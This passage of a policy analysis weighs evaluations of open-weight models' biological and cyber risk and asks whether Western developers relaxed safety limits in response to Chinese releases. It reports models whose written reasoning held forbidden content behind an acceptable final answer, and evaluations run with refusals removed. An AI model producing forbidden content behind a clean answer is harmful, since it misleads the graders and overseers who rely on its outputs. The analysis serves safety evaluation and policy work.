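SaferAI and CAISI asked the model for different things, which may explain why SaferAI found that it refused nothing. SaferAI set dual-use tasks, while CAISI used selected sensitive questions, which a model is more likely to recognize as dangerous. CAISI recorded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model could do badly on this measure by giving wrong instructions. CAISI left the model's refusals in place and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

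Visible refusals may be an incomplete measure of a model's safeguards, even when the model is unmodified. Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared Claude Opus 4.8 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and found cases where a model's final answer was acceptable but the written reasoning before it contained the forbidden content. A benchmark that grades only the final answer would miss these cases. Opus 4.8 performed better than all three open models, including the American one, so weak safeguards are not limited to Chinese developers.

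None of this measures how much the newer Chinese models could help someone make a biological weapon. UK AISI has a suitable kind of test, in which it compares models' performance at writing laboratory protocols with that of experts with PhDs. Running it on GLM-5.3, Muse Spark Open and Ergo, with refusals removed from all three, would help a lot in showing whether the Western releases added any biological capability. There is no sign yet that the US government will require such a comparison. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models concerns cyber risk, and The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open models.

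### Three explanations for the record

Western developers probably did not raise the accepted level by each using the last Western release to justify the next. By Lambert's count, more than 20 Chinese models were ahead of the best Western one before October 2026, so a developer looking for the strongest available baseline would have chosen a Chinese model. A possible exception is gpt-oss, which led the Chinese models of 2025 at troubleshooting unpublished protocols. If it kept that lead for a while, it was briefly the strongest available baseline for that skill, but no later developer is known to have used it as one.

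The releases that can be checked also fail to satisfy the whole test:

| Release | More capable in biology than earlier open models | Cited available models as a safety reason | Relaxed or passed an earlier limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Slightly, mainly in troubleshooting | Yes | No, by OpenAI's account |
| Muse Spark Open | Unknown | Not in the announcement | Possibly |
| Ergo | Unknown | Not among its stated reasons | Unknown |

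OpenAI used Chinese models as a baseline in its argument but stayed within its limit. Meta may have exceeded a limit, but it did not make that argument. For the accepted level of risk to ratchet up, the argument and the exceeded limit would have to be part of the same chain of decisions.

The evidence better supports the explanation that Chinese developers raised the level and Western ones followed. This is clearly what happened with general ability. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model in the world when it came out, and the Western models released in October came months after their Chinese competitors. Western work contributed indirectly, since Chinese developers have trained on the answers of closed American models, but Western open-weight models were not leading. SaferAI's evaluation suggests that the open-weight baseline also rose in biology, although it is a single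 study and its estimate of the gap is imprecise.

Chinese releases gave Western companies a commercial reason to publish stronger models. Amazon's customers wanted an American open model, and the House chairmen's complaint about Airbnb and DoorDash shows how much of that demand Chinese models were meeting. The record doesn't show that Chinese releases also changed anyone's view of how much biological danger is acceptable. A company might publish because of Chinese competition and still apply the same safety limit it would have applied otherwise.

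The remaining explanation is that each release stayed within a fixed limit on its own merits, which is what the companies report. OpenAI placed gpt-oss below High, and Meta said Muse Spark Open met its thresholds. OpenAI's reaction to GLM-5.3 also fits, though it concerns hacking. Z.ai thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by publicly warning about open models with such skills, and that OpenAI and Anthropic make organizations register before using their own most capable hacking models. OpenAI could have used GLM-5.3 as an excuse to relax its cyber safeguards, but it did not.

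But outsiders can't verify that the limits held. OpenAI keeps its thresholds secret. Given Meta's July finding, its October finding is hard to assess until the biology results for the two versions can be compared. A threshold that a model can meet through safety training also does little to limit an open model.

The question is hard to settle partly because a fixed limit and a comparison with Chinese models usually lead to the same decision. Meta's decision to withhold Muse Wonder, for example, is consistent with both. They would lead to different decisions for a Western model that exceeded its developer's limit but was no better than a Chinese model already available for download. Withholding the weights would show that the developer kept to its limit, while publishing them and citing the Chinese model would be the clearest evidence that the accepted level had risen. If GLM-5.2 is as capable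 in biology as SaferAI's results suggest, Western developers may already face that choice.
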